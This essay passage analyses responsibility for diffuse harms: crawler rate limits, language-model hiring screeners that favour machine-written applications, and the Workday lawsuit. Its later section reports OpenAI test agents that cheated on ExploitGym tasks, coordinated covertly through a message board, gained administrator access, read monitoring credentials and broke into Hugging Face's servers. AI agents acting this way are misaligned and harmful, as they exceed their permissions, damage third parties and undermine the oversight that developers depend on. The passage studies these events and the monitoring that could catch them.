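Ryabitsev-Prime compares overscraping to overfishing and overgrazing. The comparison shows why a considerate firm may feel foolish. If Ash slows down, Birch may use the freed capacity, and the server fails anyway. Without a rule, Ash also can't tell how much slowing down would be enough.

A rate limit gives it an answer. Suppose the owner allows each crawler 15 units. Ash can send its 10 with a clear conscience, whatever the others are doing. If the server fails while Birch sends 60 and Cedar 50, Ash may be a cause under the version of the test that counts units, but it has kept to its share and has nothing to answer for. Birch is 45 units over the limit and Cedar 35, so a fair way to divide the $8,000 is to charge Birch $4,500 and Cedar $3,500. Had the bill followed total load instead, Ash would have owed about $667 for behaving well. (Courts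 have their own ways of dividing such bills.)

Whether the rule is fair depends on the limit. If the limit were so low that nobody could make a lawful copy, firms would be in the wrong merely for doing what the licence permits. An owner may still give readers priority, since the site is for them.

A request limit fails when a crawler sends one request from each of ten thousand addresses, so enforcing it requires knowing who sent them. Since March 2026 the Foundation has been introducing limits that allow more requests from bots that identify themselves more reliably. When a crawler identifies itself, the site's owner can ask it to slow down, block it without blocking readers, or bill its operator. Disguising a crawler takes those choices away from her, which is wrong even when the load is small. If Ash sends its 10 units under false names while Birch and Cedar crash the server, Ash makes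 them harder to find and makes the owner more likely to block readers by mistake. Ash also has no grounds to complain if she doubts that it sent only 10.

Identification would also help with evidence. Shrader-Frechette's servicemen lost their claims because they couldn't prove which exposures had occurred, and a site owner who sees only home connections faces much the same problem. Even with proof, she may not be able to go to court. Techdirt's *AI Crawlers Are Harming Wikimedia, Bringing Open Source Sites To Their Knees* (2025) notes that lawsuits are not a practical option for many open source projects.

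Payment makes the most difference to donors, because a firm that pays for its load no longer spends their gifts. The owner has also agreed to that load. The Foundation sells high-volume access through a service called Wikimedia Enterprise, and Wales calls Google a great customer of it. But payment can't be a general condition of access without shutting out the archives and researchers that SourceHut's terms deliberately allow. Payment also doesn't guarantee that the site stays up for readers. If Birch pays for its 60 units and the owner spends the money on raising the server's capacity from 100 to 160, the same three crawlers no longer crash it. If she takes the money and adds no capacity, the server still fails at a load of 120, and she shares the responsibility because she sold capacity she didn't have.

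## Screening software that favours machine-written applications

Screening software ranks or rejects job applications before a person reads them. Employers increasingly use language models for this work, and many applicants use them to write their applications. If the software favours text written by a model, people who write their own applications will lose interviews they would otherwise have got. This can happen even if no employer wanted it and no developer trained the model to do it, whereas each firm behind the crawlers at least decided how many requests to send.

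### Products, papers and films

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, looked for such a preference outside hiring. They collected 109 product listings from an online shop, 100 scientific abstracts and 250 film plot summaries, all written by humans, and had language models write competing versions. For the products, GPT-4 first reduced each listing to a list of features, so that the model writing the new description had the facts without the seller's prose. For the papers, the model received the full text without the abstract, along with a word limit, because its abstracts were otherwise two or three times as long as the originals. For the films, it received only the title and year.

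A model then received both versions and had to recommend one product, one paper for a literature review or one film to buy. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, did the same task with the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, without knowing who had written each version.

| Item | Writer of the machine version | Models chose it | People chose it |
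|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% |

Models often pick whichever option comes first, as GPT-4 did in 73 per cent of one set of film comparisons. Laurito and colleagues therefore showed each pair twice, once in each order, so that this habit couldn't favour either the human or the machine text. The habit can still hide part of a model's preference. For example, if a model takes the first option 80 per cent of the time regardless of content, and otherwise picks the machine text 90 per cent of the time, the machine text wins only 58 per cent of comparisons: 40 per cent because it comes first and 18 per cent because the model prefers it.

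The comparison with people is weaker because there were only thirteen raters and, unlike the models, they could say that they had no preference. In an earlier version of the paper, Laurito, Davis and colleagues' *AI AI Bias* (2024), raters chose GPT-3.5's abstracts 114 times, the human ones 100 times and neither 35 times. GPT-3.5's share was therefore 46 per cent with ties included and 53 per cent without them. For product descriptions, leaving out the ties raises its share only from 29 to 34 per cent, so the gap between models and people on these remains wide.

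### Résumés

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, ran a similar test on job applications. They took 2,245 résumés that real job seekers had written before language models came into wide use, removed the opening summary from each, and had a model write a new one of ordinary length from the rest. The same model then compared each person's two summaries, in random order, and picked the stronger one.

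The team tested nine models: DeepSeek-V3, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral 7B, three from OpenAI (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) and three Llama models, of which one was the large Llama 3.3 70B and the other two were very small. They measured bias as a difference between two probabilities:

B = P(model picks its own summary) − P(model picks the person's summary).

The model must pick one of the two summaries, so the probability that it picks its own is (1 + B)/2. Eight of the nine models had a B between 26 and 98 per cent. After statistical controls for length, tone, word choice and similarity to the rest of the résumé, B lay between 67 and 82 per cent for five of the larger models. GPT-4o had the highest B of these five, 82 per cent, which means that it picks its own summary about 91 times in 100. Mistral 7B, with a B of 28 per cent, picks its own about 64 times in 100.

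"Self-preferencing" may be too narrow a name for this. When the models chose between their own summaries and another model's, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries more often than its own. The evidence that models favour machine-written prose in general is much stronger than the evidence that each model favours its own. An applicant may therefore not need to guess which model the employer uses.

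To estimate the effect on hiring, Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations, 30 times each, with GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 as judges. Each run took five people and entered each of them twice, once with their own summary and once with the judge's. The judge then picked four of the ten résumés, so fair treatment would give two places to each kind on average. Candidates with the judge's summary were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to make the shortlist, with the widest gaps in fields such as sales and accounting and the narrowest in fields such as agriculture. Taken as a ratio, 60 per cent means about 2.5 of the four places against 1.5. (Elsewhere in the paper "more likely" means a difference in percentage points, which would make the split more lopsided.)

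Real candidates usually differ in more than their prose, and those differences will often outweigh the style of a summary. The newest models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3, came out in December 2024, so neither experiment measures the software that employers use now. Xu and colleagues expect it to remain common for models both to write texts and to judge them, but they don't show that newer models share the bias. They did find that it was stronger in larger models, which is some reason to doubt that newer ones are free of it.

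### Whether the models reward better writing

A model may choose machine-written text because it is better. The research assistants also chose GPT-4's abstracts and film summaries more often than the human ones. Xu and colleagues themselves cite evidence that algorithmic help with a résumé improves the writing and leads to more hiring.

*Reply to Yu et al* (Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) answers critics that the study counted as bias only the amount by which models chose machine text more often than people did. By that measure, the bias towards GPT-4's text is 53 percentage points for products, 17 for papers and 12 for films. The objection has some force for papers and films but hardly any for products, where people mostly preferred the human text. Shops also often hire professionals to write their listings, so the human texts were not careless work. One could still call machine prose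 more *effective* because it persuades other machines, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that this is the risk they set out to study.

Xu and colleagues also had 18 people each rate 30 pairs of summaries. The three models they checked against these ratings kept choosing their own summaries even where the raters thought the person's was better. Each comparison had only three raters, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

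The design of the résumé experiment provides a better answer than the raters do, because both summaries describe the same person, so a steady preference for one of them can't identify the better worker. Someone hiring a copywriter may care about prose but learns little about the applicant from prose that a model wrote, and someone hiring an electrician has even less reason to care. The summary might show that an applicant knows how to use a language model, which is useful in some jobs, but an employer who wants that skill should say so in the advertisement.

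### A tilt of one percentage point

The preferences in these experiments are large. A much smaller one could still move many jobs. Suppose screening software makes 100 million choices, each between two equally good candidates, one of whom used a model to write her application while the other wrote his own. Without any tilt, the unaided writers win 50 million of these choices. If their chance of winning falls from 50 to 49 per cent, the number of outcomes that change is

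(0.50 − 0.49) × 100,000,000 = 1,000,000.

No unaided writer can show that he is among that million. Unaided writers lose 51 million choices and would have lost 50 million under fair software, so the chance that the bias caused any particular loss is 1 in 51, or about 2 per cent. Those who lost because of the bias are statistical victims, like the people with false entries in their credit files.

A larger tilt helps them less than one might expect. If an unaided writer's chance falls from one half to w, the share of his losses that the tilt caused is

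(0.5 − w) / (1 − w).

GPT-4o's bias of 82 per cent means that an applicant who wrote his own application has a 9 per cent chance of beating an equally qualified rival with a machine-written one (w = 0.09). The tilt then accounts for about 45 per cent of his rejections. Even if he always lost (w = 0), that share would only reach one half, because fair software would have rejected him half the time anyway. A court that asks whether the tilt *more probably than not* caused his rejection would therefore dismiss the claim of every evenly matched applicant, however strong the tilt. Only an applicant clearly better qualified than the winner could meet that standard, since fair software would seldom have rejected her.

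For each of the million losses, somebody else gains a place. The billing fleet, by contrast, left its customers $365 million poorer and benefited only the company. Biased screening software moves jobs from some people to others for a reason unrelated to the work, and where the bias outweighs a real difference in ability, employers get worse staff.

Screening software's preference for machine-written applications also costs applicants money. Laurito and colleagues call the price of access to a good model a "gate tax" on people who want equal consideration. If 10 million job seekers each pay $60 to have a model write for them, language model companies collect $600 million, but none of these applicants gains an advantage over the others. If one of those companies also supplies the screening model, it has a financial reason not to correct this preference.

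### The same applicant at every gate

When many employers use the same model, they make the same mistakes. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, and they call it outcome homogenisation when the same people get the same result everywhere. Suppose 1,000 people apply to the same ten employers and each employer rejects half of them, making 5,000 rejections in total. If the employers choose at random and independently, about one person is rejected by all ten, since 1,000 × 0.5^10 ≈ 1. If they all use a model that gives each applicant the same result every time, 500 people are rejected by all ten.

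Real screening falls between these extremes, because jobs differ, employers choose different settings, and weak candidates do badly with independent judges too. But the software's average error rate can stay the same while the burden shifts from many people who each lose a little to a few who lose nearly everything. The billing company's customers and shopkeepers differed in the same way. On McMahan's view, the people who fail everywhere have by far the more serious complaint.

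A tilt of one point doesn't produce such a sharp division by itself, but it affects an applicant repeatedly because she writes the same way to every employer. Over 20 two-way choices she loses a fifth of a place on average, and over 500 she loses five. The people who apply most often are likely to be those who most need work. An early loss can also lead to later ones. Laurito and colleagues describe several ways disadvantage accumulates. For example, people who earn less because of bias have less capital to draw on afterwards.

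Competition might correct a bias that only some employers share. The economist Gary Becker showed that under perfect competition the effect of biased employers disappears over time, because unbiased employers profit by hiring the good people whom others overlook. Laurito and colleagues note that bias can persist in later models that allow for market friction. Shared screening software weakens Becker's remedy more directly, because if every employer uses it, they all overlook the same people.

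Xu and colleagues add that a style the dominant model favours could become entrenched as applicants adopt it. Fewer applicants would then be at a disadvantage, but those who were would face competitors who almost all used the favoured style.

### Whether a rejection harms anyone

An employer can argue that a rejection takes nothing from applicants and only fails to benefit them, since they are no worse off than before they applied and the job was the employer's to give. A billing company that ended a goodwill discount could have made much the same argument.

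A manager who throws out every application with long sentences is foolish and perhaps unfair, but it would be odd to say that he harmed the applicants. They can still apply elsewhere, where other managers have other quirks, and that variety makes his freedom to follow his own taste easier to accept. If nearly every employer screens with the same bias, an applicant rejected by one can't make up for it by applying to the next, and she loses some of her access to paid work altogether.

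Each employer now owes the applicant more care before rejecting her, because it can no longer assume that somebody else will notice what its software missed. This doesn't mean that each employer now harms her. Each still withholds only its own job, and the rejection hurts her more because of other employers' choices.

The vendor of the screening software has a weaker defence, because the jobs were never its to withhold. An employer that advertises a post intends to give it to the best applicant it can find. If the software diverts the job from that applicant because of her prose, the vendor has blocked a benefit that the employer was ready to provide. This is closer to the enemy who removes the firefighter's net from under a falling man than to the client who stops his accountant from giving away the client's money. The comparison is imperfect because the applicant had only a chance of the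 job, while the net would have caught the man. A vendor that supplies most employers' screening software has also removed the alternatives that made a single rejection tolerable.

The vendor can defend rejecting applicants on criteria that employers asked for, because they delegated the choice to it. But no employer asked for a preference for machine prose, so the vendor can't defend that preference by saying that employers could have turned away the same applicants themselves. A recruiter who secretly rejected everyone from a town she disliked couldn't defend herself by saying that her employer was free to hire whom it wanted. If the vendor didn't intend the preference, it is less culpable than that recruiter, but it still can't claim the employers' permission.

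### What a vendor can measure and an employer cannot

Suppose someone wants to find out whether software has a tilt of one percentage point. Near one half, the standard error of a proportion over n independent comparisons is 0.5/√n. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the tilt at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a tester needs about

n = (2.8 × 0.5 / 0.01)² = 19,600

comparisons. A vendor can generate paired summaries as Xu and colleagues did and run that many automatically. An employer that makes 500 such choices a year would need 39 years of records, and these still wouldn't settle the matter, because its applicants differ in more than who wrote their applications. Having a recruiter check the shortlist doesn't help much either, since the people who lost by the tilt aren't on it.

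A vendor that has run the test and found the bias has the control and knowledge that blame requires. It also has simple remedies. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or a machine had written a résumé, and GPT-4o's bias fell from 82 to 61 per cent, Llama 3.3's from 79 to 30 and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. They then had two small models with little bias vote alongside the large one, and GPT-4o's figure fell to 30 per cent.

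Much of the panel's reduction in bias could come from added noise. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, the large model's vote would decide only when the coins disagreed, which is half the time, and the bias would fall from 82 to 41 per cent. Noise spreads rejections more evenly, which matters if the same people would otherwise be rejected everywhere, but it doesn't find better workers. A vendor would do better to remove the summary before the model judges the rest of the application.

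A vendor that has never run the test can't plead ignorance for long. Thompson held that officials can be responsible for kinds of failure that any competent official should expect, and since 2025 anyone who builds screening software on a language model has had published reasons to expect this one. The company that trained the underlying model may have had thousands of uses in mind, with hiring only one of them. It should disclose any bias it finds, but the vendor should test the model for hiring because the vendor chose to use it on job applicants.

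Employers are less to blame as long as they don't know that the software favours machine-written applications. They can still ask the vendor for test results before they buy, and a large employer could run its own test with paired applications if its contract allows. Once a vendor has reported the bias and offered a correction, an employer that leaves the correction off is like the car owner who turned on the "assertive" setting, and it takes on most of the responsibility for its own rejections.

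This division fails if only employers can be held to account. According to the law firm Epstein Becker Green, a federal court in California raised the extreme case of a vendor knowingly selling software that automatically rejected all graduates of historically black colleges, and asked whether anyone would be liable. The employers might not know what the software did, and the vendor would know but would not be the employer.

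### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit against Workday tests whether a vendor can be responsible for what its software does at many employers at once, although the case does not concern machine-written text. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software for personnel, payroll and purchasing. The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* gives the company's own figure of almost one million job applications a day in 2024. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in 2023. He says employers using Workday's tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours. The suit now alleges discrimination by race, sex, age and disability.

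In January 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against Mobley because he had not alleged enough to show that Workday was an "employment agency", as the law firm Proskauer explains. He amended his complaint, and in July the court let him proceed on the theory that Workday was an agent of the employers (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024). In a passage that the law firm Seyfarth quotes, the court accepted that makers of spreadsheets and email programs are not agents, because employers delegate no responsibility to them. Workday was different because its tools allegedly "perform a traditional hiring function of rejecting candidates at the screening stage".

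Judge Rita Lin has dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those of disparate impact, which require proof that a practice fell more heavily on a protected group, regardless of intent. On 22 June 2026 she let most of an amended complaint go ahead, including claims under California law, and dismissed a limited claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026). Many of the plaintiffs neither live in California nor applied for jobs there. However, they alleged that the scores and rejections came from Workday's operations in California, according to lawyers on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris. The court treated that allegation as enough for the California claims to proceed at this early stage, so it did not have to see the rejections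 only as separate acts by distant employers.

Hoff (2026) reports in *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class* that in September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify a class so that applicants could sue together, arguing that the case is too expensive and complex for individuals. According to Duane Morris, they say that Workday applied common screening logic across its customers. More than 15,000 people have joined a separate group for age claims, which Judge Lin provisionally certified in May 2025.

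Workday asked the judge on 10 November to refuse to certify the class and to dissolve the age group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings, in which the company calls itself a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. Workday says that two different companies built the three features at issue and trained them on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. It also says there is no evidence that the features ever scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data lacked it. If this is right, the software is much less of a monoculture than the plaintiffs claim, and it may have no single bias.

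Workday also makes a weaker argument, based on applicants reporting the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. Most applications fail at both groups of employers, so a bias of several percentage points could easily go unnoticed in such reports. Mobley's 100 rejections prove little for the same reason. If each application had a 2 per cent chance of success, about one applicant in eight would fail 100 times in a row even without discrimination.

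Only aggregate results can settle the question, so it matters greatly whether the applicants can keep suing as a group. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) reports that if Judge Lin dissolves the age group, Workday wants the members' claims dismissed but the members left free to sue individually. Each would then have to show what the software did to her, which may be impossible even if it harmed thousands of them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, and no court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminate against anyone.

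A victory for the plaintiffs would not directly protect people who write their own applications, because these discrimination laws do not treat them as a protected group. They might still have a claim if the preference for machine-written applications disproportionately harmed older or disabled applicants, or those of a particular race. Laurito and colleagues leave open whether part of the models' preference is a reaction to signs of race, class, gender or nationality that appear in some people's prose but not in a machine's.

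## The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to break into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face knew within days that somebody had broken in. The case tests control and foresight, on which the argument for responsibility gaps depends. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack anyone, and OpenAI discovered that they had a week after the attack ended. The case is not evidence about imperceptible contributions, because the harm was noticeable and coordinated.

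### What happened in July

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In its technical report that August, OpenAI said it had switched off some safeguards so that the test would measure the models' full abilities. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 per cent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

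According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the research organisation METR with Redwood Research, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July and meant each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through an improvised message board. By the end of 13 July, they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

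Many of these agents had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. So the agents looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on the agents looking for solutions. The attack gained them nothing, because the answers they already had would have passed.

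The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 20 July, while following up an alert about its internal systems, OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents.

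There is better evidence about the agents than about OpenAI. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to the agents' behaviour between 26 June and 13 July, and could remove non-public information from the report. Almost all the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew, and when, comes from the company itself.

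### The argument that nobody is to blame

Matthias made his argument about machines that keep learning in use. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow extended it to autonomous weapons. Applied to Hugging Face, it has six steps:

1. People deserve blame for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could have foreseen what it would do.
2. Nobody at OpenAI controlled the agents' decision to attack Hugging Face, or could have foreseen it.
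3. So no human deserves blame for the attack.
4. A machine deserves blame only if it is a moral agent.
5. The agents are not moral agents.
6. So nobody deserves blame for the attack.

Sparrow thought it unfair to blame the programmer, the commanding officer or the machine for a war crime that an autonomous weapon commits. He also thought somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, so he concluded that armies should not use such weapons. He didn't offer the responsibility gap as an excuse, though a company might welcome it as one. If he is right, a company that expects such a gap has a reason not to run the machine.

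The first step is close to the conditions for blame that Porter and colleagues set out, and few people would dispute the fourth. That leaves the second and fifth steps to examine.

### What OpenAI could control

OpenAI chose the model, the tasks, the number of agents, how long they could work, which systems they shared and how closely anyone watched them, though it didn't choose any agent's moves. It was the developer, operator and user, so it cannot blame another firm in one of those roles, as the makers of the scheduling assistant could.

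OpenAI had also unintentionally shaped the agents' dispositions. When it reviewed the research model's training afterwards, it found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when the proper tools were missing or broken. Training sometimes rewarded them for this. In one case, an agent broke into the hidden program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received a high reward.

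OpenAI found that the more agents reasoned, the more likely they were to use the message board. It had let some of them reason far more than its products allow.

Then there is the number of agents. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a message board. If a company runs 30,000 of them, and their chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.9999^30,000 ≈ 0.95.

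One agent is enough, because the others can find the board and join in. These figures are illustrative, since METR gives no exact number of agents and nobody has measured the chance for each. Agents that share a model are also not independent. But an operator doesn't need exact figures to know that adding agents makes a rare act more likely to happen somewhere.

OpenAI had a good reason to turn off some of its safeguards. A filter that blocks hacking would spoil a test of hacking ability, and without such tests a company can't know what protection a model needs before release. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring, because a monitor can read an agent's reasoning without interrupting its work. OpenAI already ran such monitors, but mainly on agents that wrote code for its staff. It estimates that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached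 Hugging Face. The monitors available in June might have done worse, since OpenAI improved them after studying the incident. Still, the estimate suggests that OpenAI could have supervised the agents more closely with a kind of tool it already had.

OpenAI was also able to stop the agents. On 19 July its staff began shutting down the test about five and a half hours after an alert. At that speed, a warning a day before the breach would have given them plenty of time to prevent it.

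What the agents did inside OpenAI that same day makes it harder to argue that the company had control of them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they gained administrator access to part of the company's cloud systems and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. If they had used these credentials to keep the tool from detecting them, OpenAI might have lost control of them. Even then, a driver who falls asleep at the wheel has no control when he crashes, and we blame him for driving when he knew he was tired. To avoid similar blame, OpenAI would need to show that it had no comparable warning.

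### What OpenAI had already seen

| Date in 2026 | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who handled the July incident did not yet grasp its significance |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to ExploitGym agents that were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
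| 5 July | Agents had overloaded a shared internal service and taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | No further alert | Tests resumed |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in internal systems | Staff stopped the test and, a day later, found the link to Hugging Face |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, "some early signals" could have led it to respond sooner. It can still say that nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face. Whether that is an excuse depends on how specifically one describes the harm. Nobody could have foreseen that 700 agents would attack this particular company on 11 July. But if it were enough to foresee that something would go wrong, people would be to blame for every accident, because anyone can foresee that.

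A better test is whether the person already had good enough reason to take a precaution that would have prevented the harm. Suppose a builder leaves a trench unlit after two pedestrians have stumbled into it, and a cyclist then rides into it and breaks his neck. The pedestrians' accidents had given the builder good enough reason to put up a lamp, which would have saved the cyclist. He can't excuse himself by saying he expected a different victim or a milder injury.

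By 6 July, OpenAI's staff collectively knew that agents were communicating when they were supposed to be isolated, that some had reached the internet without permission, and that some had taken over an internal service. They had reason either to keep the tests paused until they understood this behaviour or to watch the agents much more closely when the tests restarted. They sensibly closed the known routes and reported the weakness to the company that made the software, but this response was too narrow because the agents were still disposed to look for such routes. The research model had trained during the weeks when agents were using the earlier message board, and the next test included the same impossible tasks. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again and had a new board.

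This case against OpenAI is weakest on whether the company foresaw a risk to other people's systems, since accepting a risk to its own servers doesn't show that it did. Yet agents that are assigned to break into software, and have already got online without permission, have no obvious reason to stay within the company's systems. Agents in training had used other people's Hugging Face accounts in May, but this is poor evidence of what staff knew, because OpenAI finds no connection between that activity and the July attack and doesn't claim that anyone noticed at the time.

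The scale of the attack was harder to foresee than the intrusion. One of the outside investigators, writing on Planned Obsolescence, called the incident "absolutely wild". The billing company could predict its yearly total of false credit entries, because one error had no effect on the next. OpenAI could make no such calculation about agents that copied one another. On 11 July, METR found, the share of agents on the board that were taking part in the attack rose from about a fifth to over 90 per cent, after one agent found a way to read Hugging Face's files. But nobody needs to predict a total to have reason to stop a test. It seems fair to blame OpenAI for failing to prevent an intrusion, and to blame it less for not expecting one that involved 700 agents. (Whether it did the harm or allowed it depends on the same considerations as for the maker of driverless cars.)

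### Safe agents and unsafe groups

OpenAI might have had a better excuse if every model had behaved well when tested alone. Bariach and Law argued in *Noema* in November 2026 that models that behave well individually can still be unsafe as a group.

Activity on the message board lends this some support. One agent, which had inherited the notes of the agent that started the board, handed out hundreds of assignments. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also recruited "sacrificial" colleagues, which ended their own runs early so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. An agent would be unlikely to end its own run early if it had no interest in the others' tasks. METR believes that the agents together achieved results that even a very long-running agent could not have achieved alone.

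Agents also adopted goals from one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that wanted to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, reasoned that it should not do real harm there, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. Testing the first agent alone might have shown only its hesitation.

Still, training had rewarded some of the models for cheating, and agents were trying to get around the restrictions before they found the board. In OpenAI's later experiments, running a model with the standing instructions and software of OpenAI's products could reduce its tendency to break into systems outside its task more than a hundredfold. So much of the trouble came from how OpenAI had trained and set up each agent. The incident supports the claim that tests of one agent at a time will underestimate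 what many can do together, which is narrower than Bariach and Law's claim.

Even the narrower claim matters for operators, because showing that one copy of a model is safe doesn't show that an operator can safely run ten thousand copies on systems they share. The developer may not know how many copies a customer will run or what those copies will be able to reach. The operator decides both, so it has to test the copies as a group or have someone else do it. OpenAI was both developer and operator, so it couldn't leave this responsibility to another party.

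### Whether the agents are to blame

Some of the agents' reasoning reads as if they knew they were doing wrong. One wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized," noted that the outside service had nothing to do with its task, and then reminded itself that the goal was to get a solution. At least one other agent judged the plan malicious and took no part.

The agent that stayed out acted differently from others in similar positions, but chance can also produce such differences. Its behavior therefore doesn't refute Porter and colleagues' assumption that AI systems cannot choose to act otherwise. A sentence about permission also doesn't prove that the agent that wrote it understands why permission matters. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Lack of malice wouldn't clear a person who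 knowingly used stolen access, but it makes the agents seem more like very persistent test-takers than criminals.

OpenAI's responsibility doesn't depend on whether the agents are moral agents, because what it knew and could have done is the same either way. On Kaiserman's view, a second culprit doesn't reduce the first one's responsibility. If the agents are moral agents, OpenAI resembles an employer whose staff break the law after several warnings, and such an employer isn't blameless. If they aren't, it resembles the owner of a dangerous machine.

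The agents' status matters more for punishment. The philosopher John Danaher describes a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish whoever did the harm but find only a machine, which is not a suitable target. OpenAI has since encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. These measures may prevent another attack, but they are hard to see as retribution.

### Four kinds of gap

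Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think that "the responsibility gap" is really four gaps. A *culpability* gap exists if nobody deserves blame for a harm. A *moral accountability* gap exists if the people behind a machine cannot explain or justify its actions to the people it affected. A *public accountability* gap exists if the public cannot get such an explanation from the institutions that use the machine. An *active responsibility* gap exists if the people who ought to prevent harm do not know their duties or cannot carry them out.

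There is little sign of a culpability gap at OpenAI, given the warnings in June and July. A gap in moral accountability is easier to see, because the best outside explanation of the attack relies partly on one of the two models that took part in it. Most of the transcripts were so long that the investigators left much of the reading to other agents running on that model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators caught these agents making mistakes and could not rule out that the agents had lied.

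People outside OpenAI want answers, even though the concept of public accountability fits government bodies better than private firms. The Decoder reports that METR has called for deeper inquiries into whether such behaviour emerged unexpectedly and which training runs reinforced it. A company can decline to host such an inquiry, but it has less choice about a subpoena, and Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has sent OpenAI one.

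OpenAI's own account is most damaging on the question of active responsibility. One team saw the message board in May, on-call staff saw it in June, and the leaders who dealt with the July incident did not understand what it meant. Each group may have had too little information to deserve much blame, but the company as a whole had all of it.

This supports Joan Llorca Albareda's 2025 argument that the responsibility gap is another instance of the problem of many hands. The difficulty is then to identify who in the organisation should have put the pieces together, and it would be much the same for a danger that didn't involve AI, such as a leaking pipe. Thompson's remedy was to assign people to watch for the next failure, and OpenAI has adopted something similar. It plans to specify which teams respond to misbehaving agents and who may stop a run. If on-call staff cannot establish within 30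 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The problem of many hands can't explain every case, though. If there was ever a culpability gap, it was in May. On the 12th, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking whether other agents had it. If that note had led to an attack on another company within the hour, OpenAI would have had no earlier message board to learn from, even if everyone there had pooled what they knew that morning. Researchers had known for a decade that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks, but that warning was much vaguer than the ones OpenAI had by July.

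Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. According to *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026), he proposes a corrective responsibility, which concerns what people should now put right. Peter Königs doubts that such gaps would be a real problem if they existed. The imagined attack in May supports Königs's view. OpenAI should apologise, repair the damage and compensate the victim, but doing so would not show that anyone had deserved blame. A gap in blame would remain, though it might do no harm if somebody could use law or contract to make the company pay.

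Danaher has also argued that some responsibility gaps are tolerable or even welcome. Some choices wrong somebody whatever one does, and letting a machine make them may spare people heavy guilt. The attack on Hugging Face was not such a choice, because nobody had to lose anything and the agents gained nothing from it. Being too tolerant of these gaps is also dangerous, because if ignorance reliably removed blame, a company would have a reason to monitor its agents less. Pettit had a similar worry about corporations.

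### A proof that no one can be accountable

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to have proved that in some groups of people and machines, no acceptable way of dividing responsibility exists. They give each member a share of the responsibility for each type of outcome, and require four things:

- **Attributability:** a member may have a share only if its action affects the probability of the outcome.
- **Foreseeability Bound:** a member's share may not exceed the probability that it could assign to the outcome, given what it did and knew.
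- **Non-Vacuity:** at least one member's share must reach a fixed minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to one.

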